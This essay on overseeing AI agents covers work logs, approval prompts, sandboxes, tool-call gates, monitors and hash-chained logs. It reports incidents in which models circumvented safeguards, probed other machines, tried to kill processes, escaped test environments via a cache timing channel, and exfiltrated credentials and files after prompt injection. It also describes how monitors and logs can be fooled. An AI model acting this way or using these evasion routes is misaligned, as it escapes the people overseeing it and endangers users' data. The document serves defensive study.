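The work log was still part of the design in August 2026, when *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described it for business customers. Chrome's browsing history also marks pages the agent opened in the background. This helps a user who looked away, although a list of pages would not normally show what the agent typed into them.

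OpenAI's products have changed so quickly that descriptions from a year ago are mostly out of date. ChatGPT agent is gone, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas, the company's browser, would stop working on 9 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT now acts on the user's machine in desktop programs, a browser inside the ChatGPT app, and the user's ordinary Chrome.

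The built-in browser is the easiest to watch because the user and ChatGPT see the same page. ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a looser setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. When Codex operates desktop programs, the user can stop it or take over at any time. OpenAI tells users to stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or passwords, but in the same instructions it recommends the feature for running a limited task in the background while the user works on something else.

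ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation, pausing when it needs information or confirmation. At launch it could not sign in to websites, which limited the harm it could do unwatched. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a later version that can return to a signed-in session. By default it asks before using a website, and it needs separate confirmation for consequential actions.

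Earlier OpenAI products sometimes required the user to watch. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for certain sites. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the agent in Atlas paused on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. The instructions for the cloud browser have no such rule and rely on confirmations instead. This is probably a sensible trade, since software can check that a tab is open far more easily than it can check that somebody is paying attention to it. With a good confirmation, the user can also judge what they are being asked to approve. OpenAI's *Notes de la versió* (2026) describes a payment feature from November 2026 that shows the user the merchant, the items, the total and the card before they authorise the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

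Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets out the most explicit rules on visibility, for agents that work inside Windows. It states that all of an agent's actions should be observable and distinguishable from the user's. Agents must be able to produce logs, and Windows should be able to verify their actions with a tamper-evident log, which lets readers detect changes to its entries. Users should be able to review the steps of a plan, approve it and monitor its execution. These were design principles for a preview that was off by default, so Windows agents may not all meet them now.

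In that preview, the agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session while the user does something else on the same computer. The separate account makes it much easier to tell later who did what, but it also means the agent doesn't work on the desktop in front of the user.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) puts more weight on containing agents, attributing activity to their own identities and letting IT teams observe and control them. It announces that the first release of its contained sessions will support non-interactive use, meaning work without a desktop that a person operates. An IT team may be much better than an employee at recognising an attack, but it is no better placed than an auditor to know whether the employee wanted a particular email sent.

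### When there is too much to watch

The obvious objection is that nobody can watch everything their agents do. A user may have several agents running at once, some overnight, and each may delegate work to others. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in long runs and doubt that users can reasonably monitor every step.

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. To act outside the sandbox, it needs approval, by default from the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At ten seconds per action, a person would need two hours to handle the approvals and almost 28 hours to watch all 10,000 actions.

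Many users respond by giving up some control. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. Others switch off the restrictions entirely. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which people get used to prompts and stop reading them, as a central weakness of human oversight. Users are unlikely to give constant attention even when a design depends on it, though how often they miss an unwanted action is a separate empirical question.

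The usual reply is that a stream should show exceptions. Bengio and colleagues recommend that the organisation deploying an agent choose which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. They cite a commitment by a group of Chinese developers to show users the full chain of actions and draw attention to critical ones. Users can then ignore routine file searches but still see them if they want to.

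OpenAI uses a version of this in Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Across OpenAI's internal use, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The ratio depends on the task and the settings, but the reduction is large enough to make long runs practical.

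A person or program still has to decide what counts as an exception. The case for the user as overseer depends on knowledge that only the user has, and a filter lacks that knowledge. Auto-review considers the user's intent but can only infer it from the instructions and the context. Chrome uses a separate model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal, which has the same limitation. Such a model might well stop the forward to the broker, since the tenant asked only for a summary and a draft. But if the tenant had written "deal with anything urgent", the forward might look helpful, and neither of the two tenants at the start would hear about it.

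A filter that selects actions by their consequences would leave more of the judgement to the user. It could flag any document the agent sends to a new recipient, without predicting whether the user would approve. Both tenants would then see the payslip being forwarded, and one of them would object. The filter would also interrupt users more often, including the tenant who was happy to have the payslip sent. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, decide when the agent should check in and when it needs approval. This helps with risks users anticipate, but few tenants would think to write a rule about payslips.

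### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives the fullest account of a company turning to this kind of oversight after a failure. It describes an internal, general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model began to behave in ways that existing tests had not revealed.

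The model was too persistent. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In one case, the model wrote in the user-visible response stream that it was getting around a safeguard, but this warning could help only if somebody read it in time and acted.

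OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model further, partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and found that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. It added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole, rather than one action at a time, for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

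This design answers the objection about attention better than a live stream does. The user doesn't have to watch days of work, and the pause gives them time to think. It also divides the task sensibly, because the monitor can read everything and the user knows what they asked for.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of situations from its internal use in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no percentages or counts. The model did not always attempt the same action in the replay, because it behaves somewhat randomly and OpenAI could not reconstruct each situation perfectly.

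Whether the misses deserve the word "low" is a matter of judgment. In one, the model lost access to a machine and began exploring others without a good reason. It got into some of the same user's machines and tried but failed to get into some of their colleagues'. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine in a shared computing system. The command timed out before it took effect, but a user with unsaved work on that machine might not have called the attempt minor.

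OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring it, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This is encouraging evidence for the safeguards as a package, but it reveals little about how much the user contributes. OpenAI did not report how often users were alerted, how closely they looked or how often they made the right choice. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who could presumably follow a technical record that would confuse the tenant. The replay used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it mostly tested whether the safeguards handled known problems, rather than new kinds of failure.

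The user's knowledge also helps correct only one of the monitor's two possible mistakes. If the monitor pauses a session over something the user wanted, the user can say so and let the work continue. But when it misses something the user didn't want, no alert appears, and the user will find out only by opening the session and reading it.

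## The case for stopping actions before they happen

By the time the tenant opens the session and finds the forwarded payslip, it is too late to do much. People who favour preventive controls conclude that an agent should be unable to take such an action, so that nobody has to notice it in time. Jing (2026) argues in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, whereas an agent that gets an action wrong has already acted.

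Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic therefore puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can do. These limits apply whether the failure comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker.

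In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a Claude Code prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Checking the action against the user's wishes would not have helped, because the user had typed the request. Blocking either unknown outside addresses or access to the credentials file would have stopped it.

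It would be simpler to tell the model to ask first. Jing gave three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) a standing instruction to get explicit approval before anything dangerous, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. By Jing's count, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. But that count treats a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request, so it penalises a model for following the instruction. The models' inconsistency is better evidence against relying on instructions. A model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

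### Where each barrier would act

The simplest barrier for the mail assistant is a credential that can read messages and save drafts but can't send. The tenant asked only for a summary and a draft, so they would lose nothing. The mail provider enforces the limit, so the forward would fail even if the model and the harness both made a mistake. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run business systems, recommends pairing every tool that acts with one that only proposes the action, as saving a draft does for sending mail. This barrier stops working once the tenant wants the assistant to answer the landlord itself, because permission to send typically covers every recipient, including the broker.

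Short-lived credentials would stop someone from using a copied credential the next day, but they would not have stopped the forward at 09:14, when the task was still running. In Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The isolated environment gets a weaker token for one session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's access.

Isolation restricts which files and programs the agent can reach. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the code can read only the folders the user has chosen. If the payslip had been in a folder on the tenant's computer that the tenant had not chosen, the code could not have read it. But it was in the mailbox, which the assistant had to read to do its job.

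OpenAI chose a looser boundary for Codex. According to its *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands can by default change files only in the project folder but can read much of the rest of the machine, because programming tools need files from many places. Network access is also off by default, so a command that reads a password file can't upload it directly. Anthropic argues that each restriction depends on the other, because without network limits an agent could send out private keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

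Network limits are attractive because most of the lasting effects an agent can have require a request to an outside system, as *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes. OpenAI's own policy, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026), allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A policy like this would have stopped the assistant from uploading the payslip to the broker's website, but not from forwarding the email, because that request went to the tenant's mail provider like every other request in the run.

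The barrier has to check the contents of the tool call to catch the forwarded message. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* places a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks both the tool's name and its arguments, since the same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments. The tenant's gateway could allow attachments to go only to people the tenant has written to before. Because the call to forward a message doesn't mention an attachment, the gateway would have to look up the original message to apply this rule.

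*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks at a lower level than the tool call, because one tool call can start a script that does many things. It intercepts each request a running program makes to the operating system before the operating system carries it out. Fixed rules decide the common requests, and an AI model judges whether the others are necessary and safe. If a script tidied a folder and also tried to upload a payslip, AgentBouncer could let the tidying continue and refuse the upload.

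A rule can also lead to an approval prompt. Anthropic's documentation says a tool call in Claude Code can run, be blocked, or require the user's approval first. For forwarding the payslip to the broker, the prompt would have to name both the payslip and the broker, not just the tool.

Separation of duties is an old accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In Jing's version, a planner drafts the action and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer, the gate refuses the action. An executor runs only what has passed the gate, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

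Each approval in this design covers the exact content that will run and works only once. Suppose the tenant approves an email to the landlord with the lease attached. If the approval covered only a description of the email, the agent could swap the lease for the payslip before sending. If it worked more than once, the agent could use it to send a second message. Jing added both restrictions after tests revealed these faults in earlier versions.

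### What the Aegis test measured

Nian and colleagues developed Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the configured rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. They report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in their test before the attacks had any effect. The attacks covered seven categories from a standard security list, including attempts to steal data and instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

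The speed result is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend much on which attacks the researchers chose. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a similar gate that took a median of 53 milliseconds, which is slower but still hard for a user to notice. The false alarms are also tolerable, though not negligible, since a run of 300 calls would produce three or four at the same rate. However, the harmless calls in the test were things like database queries and file reads, and it is probably harder to tell a harmless email from a harmful one.

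The perfect score is much weaker evidence of what Aegis would miss in use. Nian and colleagues curated the 48 attacks, so each was an example of a danger that somebody had already recognised. They list this among the limitations and ask for people outside their group to replicate the results. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything Aegis will face, a gate that missed 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of blocking all 48.

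The payslip would be a harder case than most curated attacks. It needs no attacker, the broker's address looks like any other, and mail assistants normally forward messages. Aegis would stop it if someone had written a suitable rule, but a test of recognised attacks can't measure how often people will have written the rule they need beforehand.

### How much the layers add

Jing's test is more informative because it compares versions of the system with and without particular barriers. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by using another name for a protected file. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which leaves 117.

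| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the gate. The gate checks the text of a command, which an agent can write in many ways, while the sandbox acts on the file that the command reaches. The check on exact content made no difference to these attacks, but in a separate group of 31 cases of tampering after approval, it raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

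All the wrong refusals came from the sandbox too. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed in the sandbox. Jing first measured a wrong-refusal rate of 20.4%, then lowered it to 11.1% after finding that the simulation had counted some reads as writes. Aligning the two boundaries more closely would presumably reduce the rate further, but one in nine is high for a user who expects the agent to finish by itself.

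The 7.7% also calls for some caution because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. None of these five was among the five that the simulation predicted would succeed, so the similar rates don't confirm that the simulation is accurate. Three of the attacks that worked on the real sandbox deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, which is a mild failure. Another deleted a decoy file on a different drive, because the sandbox restricted deletion on only one drive, and the computer reported success as usual.

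Jing worked alone on one Windows machine and did not test agents that collude. Jing also scored every request for human approval as a success for the attacker, which is harsh because an attentive person might have refused some of those requests.

### Actions that no rule foresaw

Somebody has to think of an action before they can write a rule against it. Defenders of barriers can instead list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. The tenant then only has to know that the job is to read and draft. This works well for narrow tasks but badly for a request like "deal with anything urgent", where the agent is useful because it does things the tenant did not list.

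Even a short list of approved destinations can permit more than its author realises. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude then uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter let them through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. It also concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there.

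Several acceptable steps can also add up to an unwanted result, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. In an example from OpenAI, an agent inside the Codex sandbox alters a code-formatting program in the project folder, where the agent is allowed to make changes. The user's editor, which is outside the sandbox, runs that program whenever the user saves a file. The agent's code then runs without the sandbox's limits, and the change may not appear in the list of modified files that developers normally check.

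One remedy is to write rules about sequences of actions. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that bars outside network calls after an agent has read a certain class of data, unless something has cleaned the data first. The tenant's version could bar the assistant from emailing new contacts once it has opened a financial document. But a mail assistant may open a bank statement in its first minute, and the rule would then block emails to every new contact for the rest of the run, including a plumber the tenant wanted to hire. OpenAI's whole-session monitor can make finer distinctions, but it can also miss things.

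### Prompts that people approve by habit

An approval prompt leaves the difficult judgement to a person, who may start accepting requests without judging them. Anthropic noticed this approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, with users accepting nearly every request. Stricter rules make the problem worse because they require more approvals. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a different system from Aegis, found that if users had to approve every change, 1,093 of the 2,040 tool calls in five coding sessions would have needed approval.

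Designers have mostly responded by asking less often. Anthropic reduced prompts by 84% by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox. *Aegis OS* lets the agent change a copy of the files and checks the changes before they reach the originals. This, combined with advance approvals for a limited set of actions, reduced the 1,093 prompts to 35. Working on a copy does little for email, because the broker's inbox has no practice copy. Sending would still need its own prompt, although a tenant who sees one prompt a day is more likely to read it than one who sees fifty.

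The other response is to have a second model answer the approval prompts, as OpenAI's Auto-review does. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping this reviewer separate from the working agent, because an agent trained to finish tasks tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle. In tests with invented cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. It refused 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Anthropic's equivalent blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions.

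These results are good for a filter, but it still misses one overeager action in six, so it can't make an action impossible. Trębacz and colleagues accept this. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without ever involving the reviewer.

### Flaws in the isolation itself

Isolation has problems of its own, though it seems to avoid these ones because it doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, and used other agents to attack what remained. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, these agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited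 access.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how the agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them from the computers they ran on. They found a way to pass messages between isolated machines by changing the contents of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. Few people would have thought to include that method in a list of forbidden channels. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most advanced models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

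Developers can cut an agent's connection during training, but a mail assistant needs one to work. Agents in ordinary use therefore need several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. If one layer fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

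A second layer helps more when it fails in different cases from the first. If two barriers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second barrier adds nothing. Jing's gate and sandbox worked well together because they examine different things. Two AI reviewers built on similar models would probably miss more of the same actions, and an attacker, or an agent that keeps trying, will look for those.

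Anthropic's experience suggests that the weak layer of a defense is often the newest. Its virtual machines and operating-system restrictions held up, but the network filter it wrote itself allowed the user's files to be sent out.

### A barrier that also keeps a record

A gate has to read a tool call before it can block it, so it already has most of the information an investigator would want. When Nian and colleagues' gate checks a call, it records the tool, the full arguments, the time and the decision, along with the output if the call runs. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one so that tampering can be detected. The arguments for barriers and for records partly overlap here, because the same software provides both. OpenAI's controls over Codex also log approval decisions, tool results, and connections that the network filter allowed or denied. A separate AI agent reads these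 entries when a security alarm goes off.

Refused attempts are the most distinctive part of such a log. If the gate had blocked the assistant from forwarding the payslip to a stranger, the mail provider would have received no request to record, and the tenant's Sent folder would not show the email either. Only the gate's log, and perhaps the harness's transcript, would show the attempt, and the tenant would surely want to know about it before giving the assistant more permissions.

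A refusal can also help an investigator interpret what the agent did next. Suppose the gate blocks the forward, and a minute later the assistant pastes the salary figures into the body of a new email, which no rule forbids. The new email would look ordinary on its own, but after seeing the refusal, an investigator can tell that the agent may have been working around a rule. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent should not quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route, and that any such change should be visible. OpenAI's reviewer goes further by ending the run after repeated refusals.

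Many developers isolate their agents but don't log security events. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the projects it examined had no isolation, while 40% kept no log of security events. Only 5% had a tamper-evident log.

A gate's log is also least useful when the gate makes a mistake. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions in a web page lead an agent to send data through a permitted tool, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Nian and colleagues' gate recorded which component made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

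Isolation can make recording harder. Companies often run security software on their staff's computers to watch for suspicious activity, but the virtual machine that Cowork uses to confine Claude also kept that software out. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. Logs also need a way out of the isolated environment. OpenAI had kept some of its remaining internet connections open for logging, and its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

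## Whether the record matches what happened

Suppose the log of the landlord run records that the assistant saved the payslip as a draft at 09:14:07, but the broker has the payslip. Either someone changed the entry afterwards, or it was false when the harness wrote it. The usual log protections guard only against the first possibility.

An audit is only as reliable as the log entries it uses, whereas a credential without permission to send mail prevents an agent from sending it even if the log is wrong. Response streams have the same weakness as audits, because the harness usually produces both the on-screen notices and the log.

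People who want better records disagree about how to get them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) ranks append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures as increasingly strong protection for a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) argues that a log protected from tampering may still be only its writer's own account. Its title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did.

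### How a hash chain works

A fixed procedure computes a hash, or fingerprint, so the same content always gives the same one, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $H$ is the procedure, and the bars mean that the program joins the two pieces before computing the result. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), the log of the landlord run might look like this:

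| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12:40, read the broker's message | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:14:07, forwarded the payslip to the broker | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 09:15:22, saved a draft to the landlord | 7e09 | c3d8 |

If someone later changes entry 2 to "saved the payslip as a draft", a reader who recomputes its hash will get a different value, perhaps 15bf, instead of 7e09. The editor could replace 7e09 with 15bf, but then entry 3 would fail the check, because its hash depends on 7e09. To hide the change, the editor would have to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

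Someone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute the hash chain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logger for agents whose developer proposes a witness outside the operator's control. At intervals, the witness stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If it holds "3" and "c3d8", a recomputed chain will no longer match. The count also reveals the removal of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries.

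A digital signature shows who signed a log entry. The logging program signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

These checks don't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the harness writes "saved the payslip as a draft" at 09:14:07, it computes the hash from the false text, entry 3 builds on that hash, and the witness stores the result. Every later check succeeds. If the harness writes no entry for the forward, the draft to the landlord becomes entry 2, and the chain is still valid.

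*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two runs produce the same log, but in one of them the agent also did something forbidden that the log omits, then the signed entries and the witness's copy of the latest hash are the same for both runs. Checking these materials therefore cannot distinguish the two.

It is easier to prove from a log that an agent broke its permissions than that it kept to them. A single authentic entry showing a forbidden action can prove a violation, as long as there is a complete record of what the agent's permissions were. A sealed log is therefore much better evidence against the party that wrote it than in that party's favour.

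### A limit known since the 1990s

The people who developed tamper-evident logs understood this limit. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) builds on earlier hash chains, including Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents, to protect the log on a machine that an attacker might take over. After each entry, the machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and destroys the old one. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, an attacker who takes over the machine after the hundredth entry can't recover the earlier keys or rewrite the first hundred entries undetected.

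But once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. Schneier and Kelsey also noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing it takes something physical, such as a paper printout. They mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If the machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one, they wrote, it can simply send each entry there as it is created. Kelsey repeated the main caveat eight years later, in a message that Travis H. reproduces in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006): the method works only if each entry is true when the logging machine writes it.

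In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) dropped the assumption that the logger can be trusted. In their design, outside auditors repeatedly ask the logger to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw earlier. These checks can detect changes to what the logger has already recorded, but not events it never recorded.

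These methods can be applied to agents with little delay or expense. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a hash-chained log that periodically publishes a 32-byte fingerprint on a public blockchain, so that parties in a dispute don't have to agree on a trusted witness beforehand. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event will, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state outright that completeness is not one of their goals.

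The 1998 design suited a machine that logged accurately until an attacker compromised it, so there were reliable earlier entries to protect. In a dispute over an agent, the harness itself is often under suspicion, and because it has written the log from the first entry, there may be no reliable entries to protect.

### What current frameworks record

Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime, the software that runs the agent. They found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the runtime itself wrote it. In one of these, the runtime also computed a checksum over the entries. The other thirteen kept no such log.

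An AI model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People rechecked only a sample of other properties, so the main result depends on the two models and the code they quoted. It should be easy to overturn if it's wrong, because one counterexample would be enough. It covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and it doesn't cover recording systems that a company adds around a framework.

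To test the protection such a log offers, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a passage the model had never produced, claiming that all the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs. This was expected, because a hash chain only detects changes made after a record is written.

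More surprisingly, software that nobody had tampered with left tool calls out of its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and tells the model to send only one. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across the runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several at once and 14 because they contained an argument it didn't accept. Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the other two.

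SWE-agent never ran the calls it refused, so the actions missing from the record were mostly attempts that had no effect. Omitting these is less serious than omitting a sent email, but an investigator may still need to know about refused attempts, as with the blocked payslip.

The number of gaps also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues found misleading records in 4 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had 19 incomplete records, but four fell below the thresholds for this count. Some models apparently send more of the calls that SWE-agent rejects. A company that checks its logging with one model and then switches to another could therefore lose log entries without changing its own code.

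Of the 365 unaltered records in the comparison, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader couldn't tell from a record alone whether it was misleading.

### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader would notice when a record is wrong. They used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, each asking the agent to fix a fault in code. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from an established benchmark. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes, which produced the 140 primary runs.

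Three AI models then read the records, one run at a time. For each run, they also received the failing test's output from before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to identify the fault, list the agent's steps, judge whether someone had altered the record, and quote the passages that supported their answers.

The records made the faults much easier to identify. With the records, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of the primary runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Five people who each read one record per task named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks by majority vote. Claude may have had an advantage on runs that the same model had produced, but it also named the fault in 83% of the runs with DeepSeek's model and 88% of those with GPT-5.5.

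The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness recorded. By this standard, 69% of Claude's quotations were corroborated, 48% of DeepSeek's and 41% of Gemini's. The models claimed corroboration rates that were 18, 46 and 55 percentage points higher, respectively. For example, a model might cite the agent's statement that the tests passed as if it were the test output.

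To study tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change to each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added something that never happened. Each reader saw the original and the altered copy in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
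| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues treat Claude as the best reader, although it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught far more, but largely because it flagged many unaltered records too. If one record in twenty were altered and both models performed the same way, about a third of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with about one in ten of Gemini's.

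Dai and colleagues revised their method until a strong model, shown the original and altered versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. A second model did slightly better than chance. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to spot.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 accurate ones. DeepSeek did the same for 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 accurate ones. Both models were much better at detecting the added passage, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. The passage described a test run for which the record contained no output, a discrepancy that a suspicious reader could find. But when asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the same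 passage in all 14 cases as the agent's own report.

### A second account of the run

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an outside ledger, a second record written by a process that the harness doesn't control. It relies on the fact that a harness can't do any work without communicating with the model and acting on the environment.

All traffic at the model boundary goes through a logging proxy, which passes messages along and keeps a copy, so the ledger holds every request the harness sends and every reply the model returns. At the environment boundary, the ledger records each process that starts, each file that changes, and each process's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the process succeeded. Another small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes later edits to the original.

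The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. A hash chain is more useful here because the party whose conduct is in dispute no longer writes the entries.

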